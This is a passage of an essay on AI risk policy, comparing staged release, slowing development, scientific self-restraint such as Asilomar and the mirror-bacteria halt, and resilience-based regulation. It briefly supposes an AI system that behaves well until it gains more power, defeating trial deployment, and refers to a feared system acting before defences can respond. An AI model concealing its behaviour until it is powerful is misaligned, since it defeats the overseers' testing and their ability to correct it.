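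Some flaws show up when a tool is put to use. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant the doctor had already spotted the illness. Any hospital could discover the problem by trying the tool and could then switch it off.

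A trial would reveal much less about a system that behaved well until it had more power. Staged release also does not cover what a developer does with a model internally. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot recall them. Withdrawing a system gets harder as organisations lose the staff who used to do its work.

### Slowing down

Slower development gives every other control more time. If developers produce a new generation of AI every six months, and rules take as long as those that followed the Colonial Pipeline attack, about 11 generations will pass before the rules take effect. At one generation a year, five or six will pass. At that slower pace, a law that took nine months, like the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, would be in force before the next generation arrived.

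Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Inside evaluators could see failures that a company had not noticed or preferred not to report. KTVU reports that the three state legislators who had called for a common pace a week before the essay did not see their plan, Mutually Agreed Pacing, as a replacement for law.

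Opponents, including President Trump, object that a country that slows down may lose its lead. Coordination between rivals could also break competition law. And if computing power keeps growing during a pause, developers might make a larger jump when it ends, which would make earlier tests a poorer guide to the new systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a different objection. They think AI's risks, like its benefits, come mostly from use rather than development. July's breach is evidence against this, since the harm happened before release. Their stronger argument is that drastic measures could do a lot of damage if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies.

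Pacing alone is not evidence that anyone has used the extra time well, and OpenAI had another incident soon after its first pause. A pause helps most when developers say in advance what they must learn before they resume.

### Restraint before any disaster

Scientists have sometimes postponed potentially dangerous experiments without waiting for a disaster. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a relative of the bacteria in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to ask how dangerous the bacteria would be if they escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer certain experiments that combined genes from different species, and as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

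About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk, for instance by using bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory, and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines for the research it funded, and relaxed them within a few years as the danger came to look smaller than feared.

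Asilomar shows that researchers can stop work, agree on rules and loosen them as they learn, but not that they prevented a disaster, because there may have been none to prevent. Critics complain that the scientists mostly left out biological weapons and ethics, and acted partly to keep legislators from intervening.

In December 2024, 38 scientists called in the journal *Science* for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria. The molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms. Proteins use left-handed building blocks and DNA right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse them all. Immune systems might not recognise it and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought building one would take at least a decade. Several of them had been working towards that goal, including Kate Adamala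 of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her own project.

The group wanted funders to refuse support for making mirror bacteria unless strong evidence of safety appeared, but to keep funding research on mirror-image molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs. Scientists have since met in Paris and Manchester to discuss which research to restrict, though no binding international ban exists. Some chemists worry that restrictions will cover harmless work.

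Voluntary restraint can fail if one person ignores it. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, although researchers broadly agreed that it was too early to try this. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) points out that China criminalised the practice only afterwards.

AI developers have a harder task than the scientists did. Few groups could splice genes in 1974, and they relied on public money. Mirror bacteria would offer little that mirror molecules could not. AI companies compete for enormous revenues, and they most want to build the systems that people fear most.

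### The case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought societies had become too eager to prevent harm. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he contrasted anticipation, which tries to predict and prevent dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear and recover from them. He argued that people cannot learn which new things are safe without trying them, and that a rule against any trial that might cause harm would also block discoveries that save lives.

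Anticipation also costs money, and most predicted dangers never arrive. Suppose only three of 100 suspected hazards are real, and a society can afford to guard against 10. If it chooses at random, it will cover all three less than once in a thousand times. Money kept for hospitals, spare equipment and trained crews would help with whichever hazards appeared. Wildavsky added that richer societies are generally healthier, so expensive precautions can indirectly cause deaths. He accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. The portable pumps at nuclear plants fit his preference for resilience.

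Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic AI risks, along with research to reduce uncertainty about them. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, as one example of regulators adapting. Automated trading probably played a part, and regulators responded with new limits that halt trading when prices move too fast.

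Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, who study technology policy, think governments should regulate AI now and expect to make mistakes. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, they recall that early railway authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour, when the greater danger was exploding boilers. They reject the idea that governments have only one chance to regulate AI, since legislators can amend a bad rule. They want agencies to collect evidence and revise rules continually, though they admit that institutions tend to prefer stability.

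Legislators can amend a rule only while they still have the power to enforce the new version. Resilience also requires that, after any single error, people still have the means to recover and control over whatever went wrong. Wildavsky's method meets this condition when many people run small, separate trials, because one mistake then harms only a few people. Millions of copies of one AI model share the same faults and could fail together, so they are not separate trials.

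If organisations hand over control to AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, resilience, such as spare capacity and revisable rules, will usually be cheaper and wiser than trying to guess the danger in advance. These measures would help against the kind of system Yudkowsky fears only until it acted.
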